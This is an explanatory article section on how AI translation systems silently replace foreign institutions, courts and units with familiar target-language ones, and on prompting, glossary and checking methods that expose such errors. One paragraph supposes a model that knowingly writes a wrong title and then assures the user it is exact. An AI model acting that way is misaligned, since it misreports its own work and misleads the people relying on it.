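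In the cleanest comparison, Marmonier and colleagues tested OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning that covered much more than translation. Its literality score fell only slightly, from 0.610 to 0.603, about a quarter of the way to the human figure. Their index can't show whether any of that shift came from swapped terms. None of these researchers counted culture-specific substitutions before and after tuning, which would be needed to settle the question.

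Asking a model to revise its own work has a larger effect. When Marmonier and colleagues prompted the models for up to five successive translations, each meant to improve on the last, the output grew steadily freer. Both Gemma 4 models ended well below the human score, at 0.525 and 0.535. The prompts mentioned quality but not style. Repeatedly asking for a better translation may therefore produce a less literal one, with more chances for a term to change.

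### Whether models lean on English

Another possible cause is that models work in English internally, so that foreign concepts pass through English ones. The logit lens is a tool that shows which word a network would produce if it stopped partway through its computation. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied it to four open models writing in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English before the model produced them in the target language, while in two of the models small grammatical words mostly did not. In Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first ranged from 41% for Aya, the model trained on the most languages, to 71% for Gemma 2.

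Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) qualify this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on mixtures with different amounts of English, including one with none. In the larger of their two model sizes, the middle layers came to represent all the languages in a shared way with every mixture. A model trained mostly on English may still favour it, but it doesn't need English as a bridge.

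The substituted terms belong to the target language, as the prior in Bayes' rule would suggest, and don't appear to come from English. If they did, translations between two other languages should contain British or American items. Models translating *Dream of the Red Chamber* into Japanese instead produced a Japanese proverb about sleeves and a Japanese idiom about an octopus. DeepL's *riita-asia* likewise came from Finnish law.

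In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism that fits better. They argue that an LLM reads the source into a shared space of meanings and then writes from that space, using much of the machinery it uses for ordinary text in the target language. As part of their evidence, they predicted two models' BLEU scores across language pairs from each model's scores on a general-knowledge test in each language. The test scores explained 74% of the variation for Llama 3.1 and 51% for Aya, and adding a term for the particular pair barely improved the predictions. Competence in the target language mattered more than competence in the source language, although they warn that this could be an artefact of BLEU.

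If they are right, "Landrat" is represented in the shared space as something like "head of a local area", and the part of the network that writes English produces the usual English word for such a person. Their experiments didn't include offices or courts, so this explanation of the error is still a guess.

### Nowhere to put a doubt

A model answering a question can decline. According to *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities and 32% of questions about names when nothing in the prompt specified a culture. A translation model has to replace "Landrat" with something. In the worked example, it gives "mayor" a 77% chance and the exact title a 23% chance, but the reader sees the same "mayor" they would see if the chance were 99%.

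A model that is unsure of a term can put the original in brackets or add a query for the client. But users who simply ask for a translation don't request either, and scorers discourage brackets when they mistake the original term for a failure to translate. This lack of encouragement to flag uncertainty probably matters more to silent errors than any other cause, because it leaves the reader unaware that the choice was uncertain, even though it doesn't make the model choose the wrong term.

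### Ignorance, lapse or strategy

A model could choose "mayor" because it lacks the relevant knowledge, because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it, or because it follows a defensible policy of adapting to the reader. These explanations call for different remedies, and some quick tests help to tell them apart.

| Test | Doesn't know | Knows but doesn't apply it | Follows a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
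| Ask what a Landrat does | Wrong or vague answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Ask again for the sentence, with offices translated exactly | Another wrong title | Exact title | Exact title |
| State only the purpose, a stage comedy or a court file | No change | Little change | "Mayor" for the comedy, the exact title for the court |
| Draw the translation many times at random | Exact title almost never appears | Exact title appears now and then | Same choice nearly every time |

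The purpose test is the most informative, because only a strategy should change with the translation's purpose when the prompt gives no hint about terms. Random draws are weaker evidence, since a habit can be as consistent as a strategy. Asking the model why it wrote "mayor" is weaker still, because it can produce a good reason whether or not that reason affected its choice.

Existing results most often suggest that models fail to use knowledge they have. In the CanMT study, the model poorly translated many terms that it could identify in a multiple-choice probe. Ye and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained versions of one small model to reason before translating. On easy passages from specialist fields such as law or medicine, the version with general reasoning often used generic wording where the field has its own term, and averaged 61.5 on a combined quality score. A version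 whose reasoning prompt took account of the field averaged 67.4. The improvement suggests that much of the vocabulary was already there or within reach.

Reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, though. In *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason at length did better than GPT-4o on culture-specific text translated from English, but the older ChatGPT did better on a test with many technical terms. They also report that DeepSeek-R1 often generated false information while reasoning, which damaged the translation. A model that reasons its way to a false account of the Landrat is still a "doesn't know" case, even if its output looks thoughtful.

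There is less evidence that models follow a strategy. *From Utterance to Vividity* (2026) describes prompting LLMs for vivid translations of film and television subtitles. The chat models' translations resembled one another, which the paper takes as a sign of literal translation, while the reasoning models' translations varied more. This suggests that some models can translate freely when instructed to, but it doesn't show that a model chooses a strategy when given no instruction.

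### From translation errors to a model's character

The translation evidence supports the claim that these systems produce what their training made probable or rewarded, and that their output becomes less accurate where the training did not distinguish accurate translations from familiar ones. It does not support the broader claim, which the mayor sentence might seem to illustrate, that language models generally favour what sounds right over what is right.

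A general preference for plausible output does not explain several findings well. Models translate more literally than humans do, rendering idioms word for word and leaving names half translated. A question about a film's rating that mentions rotten fruit is neither accurate nor plausible. The copied English that Liu and colleagues saw would be obvious to anyone who had asked for Chinese, but it satisfied the metric. Human translators had no reward score to satisfy, yet they still wrote *Prisunic* and *lycée*.

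A selection effect can also raise the share of errors that are silent. Suppose a hypothetical system makes 100 errors, half of them odd enough for any reader to notice and half silent. Developers tune it using raters and metrics that catch most of the odd errors, leaving 5 odd errors and 40 silent ones. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors are silent, although the tuning made both kinds rarer and never favoured plausibility over accuracy. The same shift should occur wherever people correct only the errors they can see. This could be checked across generations of one model, where total errors should fall while the silent share rises.

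The cause of an error matters little to someone relying on the translation, since a remaining error is harder to spot whatever its cause. But it does affect what one can conclude about the model's behaviour elsewhere. For instance, an error that comes from a rare title and a metric that misses such errors is little evidence of whether the same model will report its own mistakes honestly.

A stronger inference would need behaviour that frequency alone would not easily explain. For example, a model might correctly explain what a Landrat is, write "mayor" anyway when asked for an exact translation for use in court, and then assure the user that the title is exact. The experiments described here ended with the translation and did not ask the model whether the title was exact.

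## Instructing and equipping a system to translate faithfully

A person who asks an AI system for "a translation into English" leaves it to choose a rendering of "Landrat" and gives it no reason to mention the choice. A better request takes more work, in this order:

1. State what the translation is for and who will read it.
2. Have the system list the culture-specific and system-bound items in the text.
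3. Look those items up in official sources and fix a rendering for each.
4. Have the system translate with the fixed renderings.
5. Have it report on every item, marking the functional equivalents and anything it could not settle.

The purpose comes first because it determines which features of an item the translation has to keep. Listing the items comes before translating so that a person can correct the list while that is still easy. CanMT's two-stage method also began with notes on the cultural items. Checking such notes against official sources before translating should keep errors in them out of the translation.

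### The instruction

Suppose that a British newspaper wants to report the case in the German sentence about the Landrat. A first request asks only for a list of the offices, courts and procedures in the German, which should produce *Landrat*, *Amtsgericht*, *Landgericht* and *Berufung*. The user then looks these up. The English version of Germany's Courts Constitution Act settles the names of the courts. For "Landrat" the districts' own websites disagree, so the user picks "district administrator" and sticks to it. The full instruction might then read:

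> Translate the German text below into British English for newspaper reporters who do not read German. They will use it to work out who did what and whom to telephone, so accuracy matters more than elegance. Translate "Landrat" as "district administrator" when it means the head of a German district, but not when it means the parliament, as it does in some Swiss cantons. Translate "Amtsgericht" as "local court", "Landgericht" as "regional court" and "Berufung" as "appeal", the last only where it means the legal remedy. At the first mention of any office or court, put the German name in brackets after the English, then use the English alone. If you find an office, court, law, qualification, custom or unit that I have not listed, keep the original word and add a short description. Do not replace it with a British institution. If a listed translation does not fit the sense of a passage, keep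 the German word there and tell me. After the translation, give a table with one row for every listed term that appears and every unlisted item of these kinds, including those you are sure of. Show the original, your English, where the English came from (my list, an official source you can name, or your own choice), whether it is a functional equivalent, and anything a British reader might wrongly assume. Finish with any questions that the text leaves open and that affect the translation.

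A good answer would look something like this, though the wording here is constructed and not the output of a particular system:

> The district administrator (Landrat) appealed to the regional court (Landgericht) against the judgment of the local court (Amtsgericht).

| Original | English | Source | Functional equivalent? | Possible wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landrat | district administrator | List | No | That the post is an ordinary civil-service job, when the holder is usually elected |
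| Amtsgericht | local court | List | No | None likely |
| Landgericht | regional court | List | No | That it hears only appeals |
| Berufung | appeal | List | Yes | That the court will look only at points of law |

> Open question: the sentence does not show whether the case was civil or criminal.

A reporter who reads the open question won't write that the Landrat has been on trial.

The table has a row for every item because a system can flag only the items it identifies as doubtful. If it treats "mayor" as the exact translation of "Landrat", a list of doubtful items will leave the word out. A full table shows the two words side by side, so a reader with no German can look up "Landrat". The table doesn't prevent the error, but it gives the reader a way to find it. It can still be incomplete, and an "official source" that the system names may not exist, so the user has to open it.

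Asking for a confidence score is a weaker alternative. In *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026) asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 English terms, half from Earth and environmental science and half from language technology, and for their confidence in each answer. A professional translator checked the answers against specialist texts and term databases. Average confidence was lower when a model had missed the right term, but still fairly high, especially for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. It fell the most for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For "megathrust earthquake", one model gave *séisme de mégaséquence* as the main French equivalent, which sounds like a technical term, instead of the correct *séisme de méga-chevauchement*.

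In the same experiment, one prompt asked the models to name a term's equivalent straight away, and another asked them to translate a sentence containing the term first. Both GPT models did better when they translated first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when it didn't, and DeepSeek's results hardly changed. This suggests that listing terms before translating is not always the best way to get good terms from a model. Its main advantage is that it lets a person intervene.

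### Why the instruction is so specific

A shorter instruction would name a strategy, such as "stay close to the source". Such prompts make one style more likely throughout the translation, and in CanMT's tests the semantic prompt seldom improved fidelity.

One likely reason is that "close to the source" doesn't specify how to handle a title. "Land councillor" is close in wording, and a system could treat "mayor" as close in meaning. "Put the German name in brackets" is much less open to interpretation, and the user can easily check whether the system has followed it.

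A system told to avoid British institutions might avoid "mayor" by writing "county executive", which is American, or a vague phrase such as "a local official". The instruction reduces this risk by also requiring the system to keep the original word and describe it. The instruction as a whole is untested, and its wording will need adjusting for other systems and texts.

### Glossaries and how systems apply them

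Most commercial translation services accept a glossary, a list of source terms with required translations. A system can apply one strictly or loosely.

Under the strict method, it searches only among translations that contain the required terms. If $C$ is the set of those translations, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x)$$

where $\arg\max$ means the candidate with the highest probability. In the earlier worked example, "mayor" was the more probable of the two candidates. If the glossary requires "district administrator", the mayor sentence is no longer in $C$, and the exact title wins however improbable it was.

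A glossary doesn't change the probabilities in the formula, so it can't protect terms it doesn't list. With a glossary that lists "Landrat" but not the courts, a system could still produce "The district administrator appealed against the magistrates' court's ruling to the Crown Court". This may be worse than the original error, because the correctly translated German title makes the English courts look like a deliberate choice.

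Under the loose method, the required terms are part of the input. Developers can train an NMT system on sentences with the required translation inserted beside the source word, so that it learns to copy the insertion. With an LLM, the user puts the list in the prompt, as in the instruction above. The system can adapt a term to the sentence, but it can also ignore the term.

Fitting a term to its sentence matters in languages that change noun endings. The Polish for "judge" is *sędzia*, but "the judge's decision" needs *sędziego*. A strict constraint that forces the dictionary form produces bad grammar, though this error is easy to see.

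Wrong senses are harder to see. In the Swiss canton of Basel-Landschaft, the Landrat is the parliament. If a Swiss newspaper reported that the Landrat had approved a law on school buses, a rigid glossary made for texts from Germany would produce "The district administrator has approved the law". This reads well but attributes a vote of 90 members to one official. "Berufung" has the same problem, since it can also mean a professor's appointment to a university chair. Two entries in the instruction therefore have conditions attached, and the system is allowed to refuse a listed term.

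Scores for glossary use can hide such errors. A common measure is the share of required terms that appear in the output, which a strict constraint pushes close to 100% by design, so the school-bus sentence would count as a success.

### Where the terms come from

Official databases are the obvious place to look for terminology. The EU's IATE has about 935,000 entries in 26 languages, and Canada's Termium Plus covers the federal government's legal and administrative vocabulary. But coverage is uneven. IATE has far more English terms than Latvian ones, for example. Lawyers and translators can take years to build a legal database from scratch.

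In *Building from Scratch*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a way to speed this up for Chinese, Japanese and English. They started from 35 major Chinese statutes and their official Japanese and English translations. Several AI agents, each a language model with one job, read the scanned texts, split them up, matched each article with its translations, and proposed terms and their counterparts. Legal experts reviewed the results against 17 criteria, including completeness, consistency and translation quality. Meng and colleagues report better precision and consistency than before, and say the method handles larger volumes than manual work can. Several open-source models were very good at extracting the terms.

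The experts are needed for cases such as 特許. In Japanese this word, read *tokkyo*, means a patent. The corresponding Chinese word, *tèxǔ*, means special authorisation, such as a government concession or a commercial franchise, and the word for a patent is *zhuānlì*. A program that matched terms by their written form would pair *tokkyo* with *tèxǔ*, and a Japanese reader of the translation would believe that somebody held a patent rather than a special authorisation. Even *tokkyo* and *zhuānlì* aren't perfectly equivalent, because patent law differs between the two countries.

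The method takes its pairs from existing translations, so the list reflects the translators' decisions. If the official English version of a statute uses a misleading functional equivalent, the agents will consistently extract it, and a reviewer may accept it because it is official. The list also includes only terms that appear in the statutes. The method should yield "Local Court" and "Regional Court" from Germany's Courts Constitution Act, but "Landrat" would have to come from the states' laws on districts, which are much less likely to have an official English text.

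A model can't replace such a list. Minder and colleagues conclude that LLMs are useful for suggesting equivalents but can't yet replace collections of specialist texts. It makes sense to let the model propose terms and have a person confirm them in a source the model didn't write.

### Retrieving past translations and style guides

Translation companies also keep translation memories, which store sentences with their approved translations. With retrieval, the system searches the memory for sentences similar to the new one and adds them to the model's prompt as examples. Most of the improvement in the Hong Kong platform for translating judgments came from five neighbouring paragraphs supplied in this way.

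*AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) reports the largest test, in which the translation company Welocalize evaluated its own product, a system it uses to correct draft translations. An LLM receives the source, the draft, similar sentences that humans have approved, and style rules for the language. The researchers ran the system on 71,262 segments (mostly sentences or shorter) from English into ten languages. Sixty professional translators then judged a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system had produced which version. They marked errors by type and severity and ranked the versions, with ties allowed.

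| System | Examples and style rules? | Ranked first | Share of all errors found | Terminology errors, as a share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate draft corrected by the LLM | Yes | 57% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Mixed drafts, some from the translation memory, corrected by the LLM | Yes | 47% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Google Translate alone | No | 44% | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| The LLM translating directly | Yes | 41% | 21.1% | 4.2% |
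| DeepL alone | No | 38% | 23.6% | 6.8% |

The last column multiplies each system's share of all errors by the proportion of its own errors that concerned terminology. All three set-ups with examples and style rules made at least a third fewer terminology errors than Google Translate alone. But by the same calculation, accuracy errors made by the LLM translating directly were 5.3% of all errors, compared with 4.7% for Google Translate. Examples seem to be more reliable for teaching a model a client's terminology than for keeping its translation faithful to the source sentence.

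The comparison somewhat favours Welocalize's system because Google Translate and DeepL had no glossary or client material, as Nunziatini and Speroni acknowledge. The judges could also consult the clients' glossaries and past translations where these existed, so the terminology scores partly reflect how well each system followed the client's preferences. The texts covered products, customer support, marketing and medical devices, subjects that rarely involve a foreign court, and nobody counted substitutions. A substitution such as "mayor" could have been recorded as either a terminology error or an accuracy error.

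The clearest warning concerns fuzzy matches, which are stored translations of sentences similar but not identical to the new one (here, at least 75% similar). In the mixed set-up, fuzzy matches supplied the draft for 19% of the segments but accounted for 33% of the severe errors. Nunziatini and Speroni suggest that the model may preserve or amplify faults in a draft that doesn't quite fit, but they couldn't isolate the cause.

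A fuzzy match could create a silent localisation error. Suppose the translation memory contains the German sentence about the appeal with *Bürgermeister* (mayor) in place of *Landrat*. Eleven of the twelve words are identical, so the match is over 90%, and its approved translation correctly begins "The mayor appealed". A model that relies on this draft has only one noun to change, but nothing in the sentence shows that it needs changing. Highlighting the words that differ between the stored sentence and the new one would direct attention to that noun. Nunziatini and Speroni propose filtering fuzzy matches or writing a special prompt for them.

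### GCtranslate

Canada's federal government has gone further and trained a system on its own translations. Its public servants work in English and French, and its Translation Bureau employs 683 translators. Zepporah Toh, a senior director at the department that runs the Bureau, says in the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026) that many staff had tired of waiting days or weeks for a translation and started pasting texts into free online tools. Those tools put confidential information at risk, and their French wasn't Canadian.

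The Bureau trained GCtranslate on texts by its own translators, after a long effort to clean the data, and launched it within the department in June 2025. After a trial in several other organisations, the government began a wider roll-out on 30 April 2026, due to finish in March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). By the end of June 2026, 69 organisations could use the tool and it had translated about 380 million words, as the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* records. Professionals translated about 253 million words in the year to March 2026, but the two totals cover different periods, and Toh points out that much of what staff put through the tool would never have gone to a translator.

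Training of this kind should reduce one sort of localisation error. A system trained on the Bureau's texts has seen the official French names of Canadian institutions many times, so it should be less likely to describe the House of Commons as a French *hémicycle*. The government describes the output as "adapted to government terminology and to Canada's cultural and linguistic realities".

That adaptation could cause errors in documents from outside Canada. In Canadian French, a *baccalauréat* is a bachelor's degree, but in France it is the exam at the end of secondary school. If a job applicant from Lyon lists a *baccalauréat*, a system trained on Canadian usage might well write "bachelor's degree", and the recruiter would believe the applicant had been to university. This example is hypothetical, and GCtranslate may handle it correctly, particularly if the rest of the CV makes the country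 obvious. But training only on Canadian content would make the Canadian sense more likely, and the mistranslation would give the recruiter no sign of the error.

The recruiter in this example is translating in order to read. This may be common, because about 30% of the words GCtranslate translates go from French to English, compared with about 7% of the words the Bureau's translators translate for departments. Someone who uses the tool because their French is weak cannot easily check the result.

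The official guidance requires more checking for some texts than for others. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal translation. It requires a professional to review anything with a high impact, such as a public document or a text for a minister, and strongly recommends review for everything else. The Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate*, a set of slides from the pilot phase, lists laws, contracts, health advisories and news releases as documents where errors could be serious, and emails, chat messages and minutes of internal meetings as suitable for AI. Staff can also get advice or revision from a translator, usually within one business day, according to Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026).

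This is reasonable advice for limiting damage, but it sorts documents by the harm an error could do and gives little help in identifying which words are likely to be wrong. For example, a *baccalauréat* in an informal email about a candidate would escape review. A rule that users should look up every foreign office, court and qualification, whatever the document, would close this gap with little extra work.

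MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026), published on 3 November, reports a large number of translation errors in the tool's first six months. If those months run from June 2025, they cover the pilot, not the version now reaching the whole public service. The report is not evidence that the tool substitutes familiar terms, since the errors could all be clumsy or literal translations that any reader would notice. Showing substitution would require comparing the original sentences with their translations.

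### What it costs

Faithful renderings take up more space. The mayor sentence has 12 words, and the version with German names in brackets has 18. Later mentions drop the brackets, which shortens the sentence to 15 words. But a subtitle, headline or form field may not have room for even one gloss. A neutral description is usually best there, with the German name given elsewhere, such as in an accompanying note.

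Brackets also tire readers. A long judgment may mention a dozen authorities on its first page, and a reader who meets a bracketed German noun in every line may miss what happened. A table of names at the front of the document is easier to read and just as traceable. The instruction above would be wrong for a novel, and the line about purpose should make that clear.

The main drawback is the time spent looking things up. That time is worth spending on a contract, or for a newspaper that covers German local government every week and can reuse its list. Most people won't do it for a letter from a landlord, but they could add one sentence to the request: "Keep the original name of every office, court, law and qualification in brackets, and tell me which ones have no exact English equivalent." This won't guarantee the right English title, but "mayor (Landrat)" gives the reader a word to look up.

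## Checking one translation for hidden substitutions

A translation usually comes without a table of terms, so the person approving it must compare it with the source. The procedure below checks one item at a time, because a substitution changes a word or phrase and often leaves the rest of the sentence correct.

1. List every name, office, legal term, custom and unit in the source.
2. Find the words that render each item in the translation.
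3. Ask whether those words name something that exists in the source country.
4. Look up the source item and compare it with the rendering.
5. Classify the rendering as kept, glossed, equivalent or substituted.
6. Rank the substitutions by what would happen if a reader acted on them.

The list has to come from the source text. Someone who starts from the English will pass over "mayor" as an ordinary word and miss a court that the translation left out. If an LLM makes the list, it should see only the German and preferably not be the system that made the translation, because a model that has already read "mayor" may copy it into its notes.

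In the fifth step, "equivalent" covers any English term that gives readers the information the text relies on, whether a plain description such as "local court" or a functional equivalent. An item missing from the translation is an omission, which the checker should note separately.

### The mayor sentence, item by item

German gives every noun a capital letter, so a checker who knows no German can still pick out the five nouns in the sentence about the Landrat. The ranking in the last column assumes that a newspaper wants to print the story.

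| German | English | Does Germany have one? | What the look-up gives | Class | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landrat | mayor | Yes, but under another name | Head of a district of many towns | Substituted | 1 |
| Landgericht | Crown Court | No | Regional court, for civil and criminal cases | Substituted | 2 |
| Amtsgericht | magistrates' court | No | Local court, for civil and criminal cases | Substituted | 3 |
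| Berufung | appealed | Yes | Appeal in which the court can look at the facts again | Equivalent | – |
| Urteil | ruling | Yes | Judgment | Equivalent | – |

"Crown Court" and "magistrates' court" fail at the third step because Germany has neither. "Mayor" passes because Germany has thousands of mayors, so a checker who stopped there would miss the worst error in the sentence. The fourth step catches it. A quick way to do that step is to translate "mayor" back into German, which gives *Bürgermeister*, a word that isn't in the source.

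"Mayor" ranks first because it refers to another living person. "Crown Court" ranks second because it implies a criminal trial, though a lawyer who had to send papers to the court would rank it first. "Appealed" would become a problem only if the article went on to discuss what the next hearing could decide.

The best place to look up a court is an official page that exists in both languages. The European e-Justice Portal describes Germany's courts in English and German, so a checker can match "local court" with *Amtsgericht*. The abbreviation GVG, for the statute that sets up the courts, appears in both versions and helps to locate the matching passage. The English page translates the statute's title as "Judicature Act", which British lawyers associate with reforms of the 1870s, but it also gives the German title in brackets, so readers can tell which statute is meant.

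Dictionaries are less safe, because an entry shows what translators have written and a checker needs to know what the institution does. Langenscheidt's *German-English translation for "Amtsgericht"* offers "county court" for Britain and "district court" for the United States, both marked *etwa*, "roughly". The legal dictionary TransLegal lists "magistrates' court" as a partial match, with a warning that English writers use it less often as a reliable translation. A hurried checker could find the term there and accept it. Example sentences can also mislead. Langenscheidt quotes one from the European Parliament in which the German text calls a court in Milan an *Amtsgericht*, although Italy has no such court.

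### Reading only the English

Many people check a translation by reading it through and stopping at anything odd. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested how well this catches errors. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures fitted each message. In one message the woman had stepped on letters in many languages, but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages". The wrong picture showed notes stuck to a wall.

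Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed only clumsy English. The 63 with no Spanish showed no sign of noticing any errors, although native English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the researchers prepared the test. Visitors with little or no Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Many of them relied on the translation because they had no way to judge it, not because they believed it was right.

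These messages were deliberately simple, with nothing at stake, and none involved an institution. The mayor sentence would be harder because it has no clumsy English to notice.

### Translating back

People who can't read the language of a translation often have it translated back into their own language and compare the result with the original. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), a paper on lay users of machine translation, reports that researchers disagree about how sound this method is.

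Back-translation can fail to reveal a substitution. Suppose a British solicitor writes to a client in Germany, "The magistrates' court has fined you", and an AI system uses *Amtsgericht* for the court. The solicitor has the German translated back and reads "The magistrates' court has fined you". This matches the original exactly, but the client believes that a German court imposed the fine.

If $f$ is the translation and $g$ the translation back, the check compares $g(f(x))$ with the original text $x$. A match shows that $g$ undoes $f$ on that text, but not that $f(x)$ is right, because when both systems wrongly pair the same two words, $g$ restores the original word.

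Translated back into German, the mayor sentence might read *Der Bürgermeister legte gegen das Urteil des Amtsgerichts Berufung beim Landgericht ein* (a constructed example). Only *Bürgermeister* differs from the source, so the check would catch the mayor but miss both English courts. A more careful system would make the court substitution obvious by describing the court, as Larousse does for German readers when it defines *magistrates' court* as a court in England and Wales that deals with minor offences.

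*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured how often a back-translator repairs errors in this way. It used farm machinery manuals in 24 languages with 5,332 planted errors, including wrong numbers and units, words replaced by their opposites, missing negations and conditions, and obligations weakened from "must" to "should". A small multilingual model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the faulty texts into English, and rule-based checks determined whether each error was still visible.

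The model's back-translations initially left 94% of the weakened obligations visible. After Oksanen trained it on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the figure fell to 30%. In one Estonian text, used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model translated this as "must". The model's COMET score rose from 80.0 to 84.9 with this training, so anyone choosing a back-translator by its score would have picked the version that hid more of the weakened obligations.

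The training texts probably explain this. Where the English manuals had an obligation such as "must", 40% of the foreign versions used a form that doesn't translate back into English as an obligation, often for reasons of style. From these pairs, the model could learn to use "must" in English instructions regardless of the foreign wording. An organisation that trains a system on its own approved translations, as Canada's Translation Bureau did with GCtranslate, would therefore be wise to use a different system for translating back.

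The more often the back-translator hides errors, the less reliable a clean result is. Suppose a long document has 1,000 terms, 100 of them substitutions, and every correct term comes back unchanged. Oksanen's untrained model hid 3% of the weakened obligations. At that rate, 903 terms would come back clean, and 3 of them (0.3%) would be wrong. The trained model hid 62%. At that rate, 962 would come back clean and 62 (6.4%) would be wrong, not much better than the 10% before checking. Nobody has measured the rate for offices and courts. It could be high even for a general system, because translators and dictionaries have paired *Amtsgericht* with English courts in both directions.

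Translating back is more useful for deciding which passages to read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by translating them back into Pali and measuring how much of the original wording was lost. Reviewing the fifth that lost the most would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. A simpler score, based on how unusual the source passage was and on a comparison with other translations of it, would have caught 71.0%, and the two methods mostly found the same errors. The sample deliberately overrepresented risky passages, so both figures would probably be lower on ordinary text.

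Back-translation also gives some help to people who can read the original. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were faulty.

| Help given | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% |
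| A language model's explanation | 69.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% |

The explanations led people to abandon a correct decision in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation. With most kinds of help, people were better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones.

A British reporter who has a German court report but can't read German is in the opposite position, because a back-translation gives the reporter more German. Ki and colleagues accept that the method doesn't suit such readers. But the reporter can still compare the two German texts letter by letter and ask about any noun that has changed. In the mayor sentence, this is enough to find the *Landrat*.

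### Comprehension questions

The tables of questions in that study came from *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a system built by the same three researchers. *AskQE* has a language model write questions about the source, answer them once from the source and once from a back-translation, and compare the answers. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, translations with a misspelling averaged 0.815 and translations with an altered meaning 0.496. The method assumes that a good back-translator rarely hides an error. If the translation replaces *Amtsgericht* but the back-translation restores it, every question about the court will get the right answer despite the error.

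You can test a translation with questions without translating it back. Kleidermacher and Zou (2026), in *Science Across Languages*, had GPT-4o translate six scientific articles into 28 languages and write a quiz of 50 multiple-choice questions on each original. The model then answered the quiz in the target language, using only the translated article. To make sure it wasn't answering from memory, they used only articles on which it chose "I don't know" for every question when it had no text. The average score was 95.9%, compared with 97.3% on the English originals. The model scored 95.8% on Google Translate's versions, so the quiz barely distinguished between the two systems.

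They also gave 15 scientists a translation of their own paper into their native language. Fourteen found few or no problems with how it conveyed the information, which agrees with the quiz. But a third of the 15 thought the model had overtranslated technical terms that they would have kept in English. The Spanish version turned the energy "gap" of physics into *brecha*, "breach", where many Spanish-speaking scientists would write "gap". In French, "edge coupling" became *couplage par bord* instead of the usual *couplage par la tranche*.

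Overtranslation is a different fault from replacing one institution with another, and it did little damage to the content of these papers. But the results show that a translation can score very highly on questions about its content even when specialists object to its terms. A question tests a term only if the answer depends on that term, as these constructed questions about the mayor sentence illustrate.

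| Question | Answer from the German | Answer from the English |
|---|---|---|
| Did a higher court receive the appeal? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the person who appealed a public official? | Yes | Yes |
| Does that person run a single town? | No | Yes |
| Could the case have been a dispute over rent? | Yes | No |

A model asked to write questions about the sentence would probably produce ones like the top two, because they cover what happened. "Who appealed?" can also miss the error, because if the model that writes the answer key also mistakes a Landrat for a mayor, the key will be wrong in the same way. Questions about powers and consequences work better, and each item on the checker's list can have one, such as whether this official could overrule the town council.

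### Asking a model to mark the errors

An LLM judge can compare a translation with its source and mark suspected errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, tested this on benchmark questions that DeepL had translated from English. Professional translators, one for each of nine languages, marked the errors in 225 items. Four LLMs and xCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric trained to mark errors, did the same. A judge's mark counted as matching a translator's if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter mark.

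The main measure was

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the judge's marks that match a translator's and $R$ is the share of the translator's marks that the judge found. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Judge | $R$ | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Even the best judge missed more than half of what the translators marked. Some of the misses are only disagreements about where an error begins and ends. But GPT-5.2 marked about three passages per item and the translators about six, so it was also less strict or less thorough. Its $F_1$ ranged from 0.34 for French to 0.78 for Slovenian. Each language had only one translator, so we can't tell how closely two humans would have agreed. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. Still,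 when a judge like these finds no substitutions, that is weak evidence that the translation has none.

Thellmann and colleagues also collected examples by hand, and in one of them a unit changes partway through the text. An American law question concerns a "200-acre tract", which the Danish version gives first as "200 acres" and later as "200 hektar". Two hundred hectares is about 494 acres, so the change makes the property about two and a half times as large. The mixed units might make an attentive Danish reader suspicious, but the text would have looked normal if DeepL had written "200 hektar" throughout. In a Romanian version of an arithmetic problem, the substitution is consistent. Almonds cost $10 a pound in the English and $10 a kilogram in the Romanian, which cuts the price by more than half.

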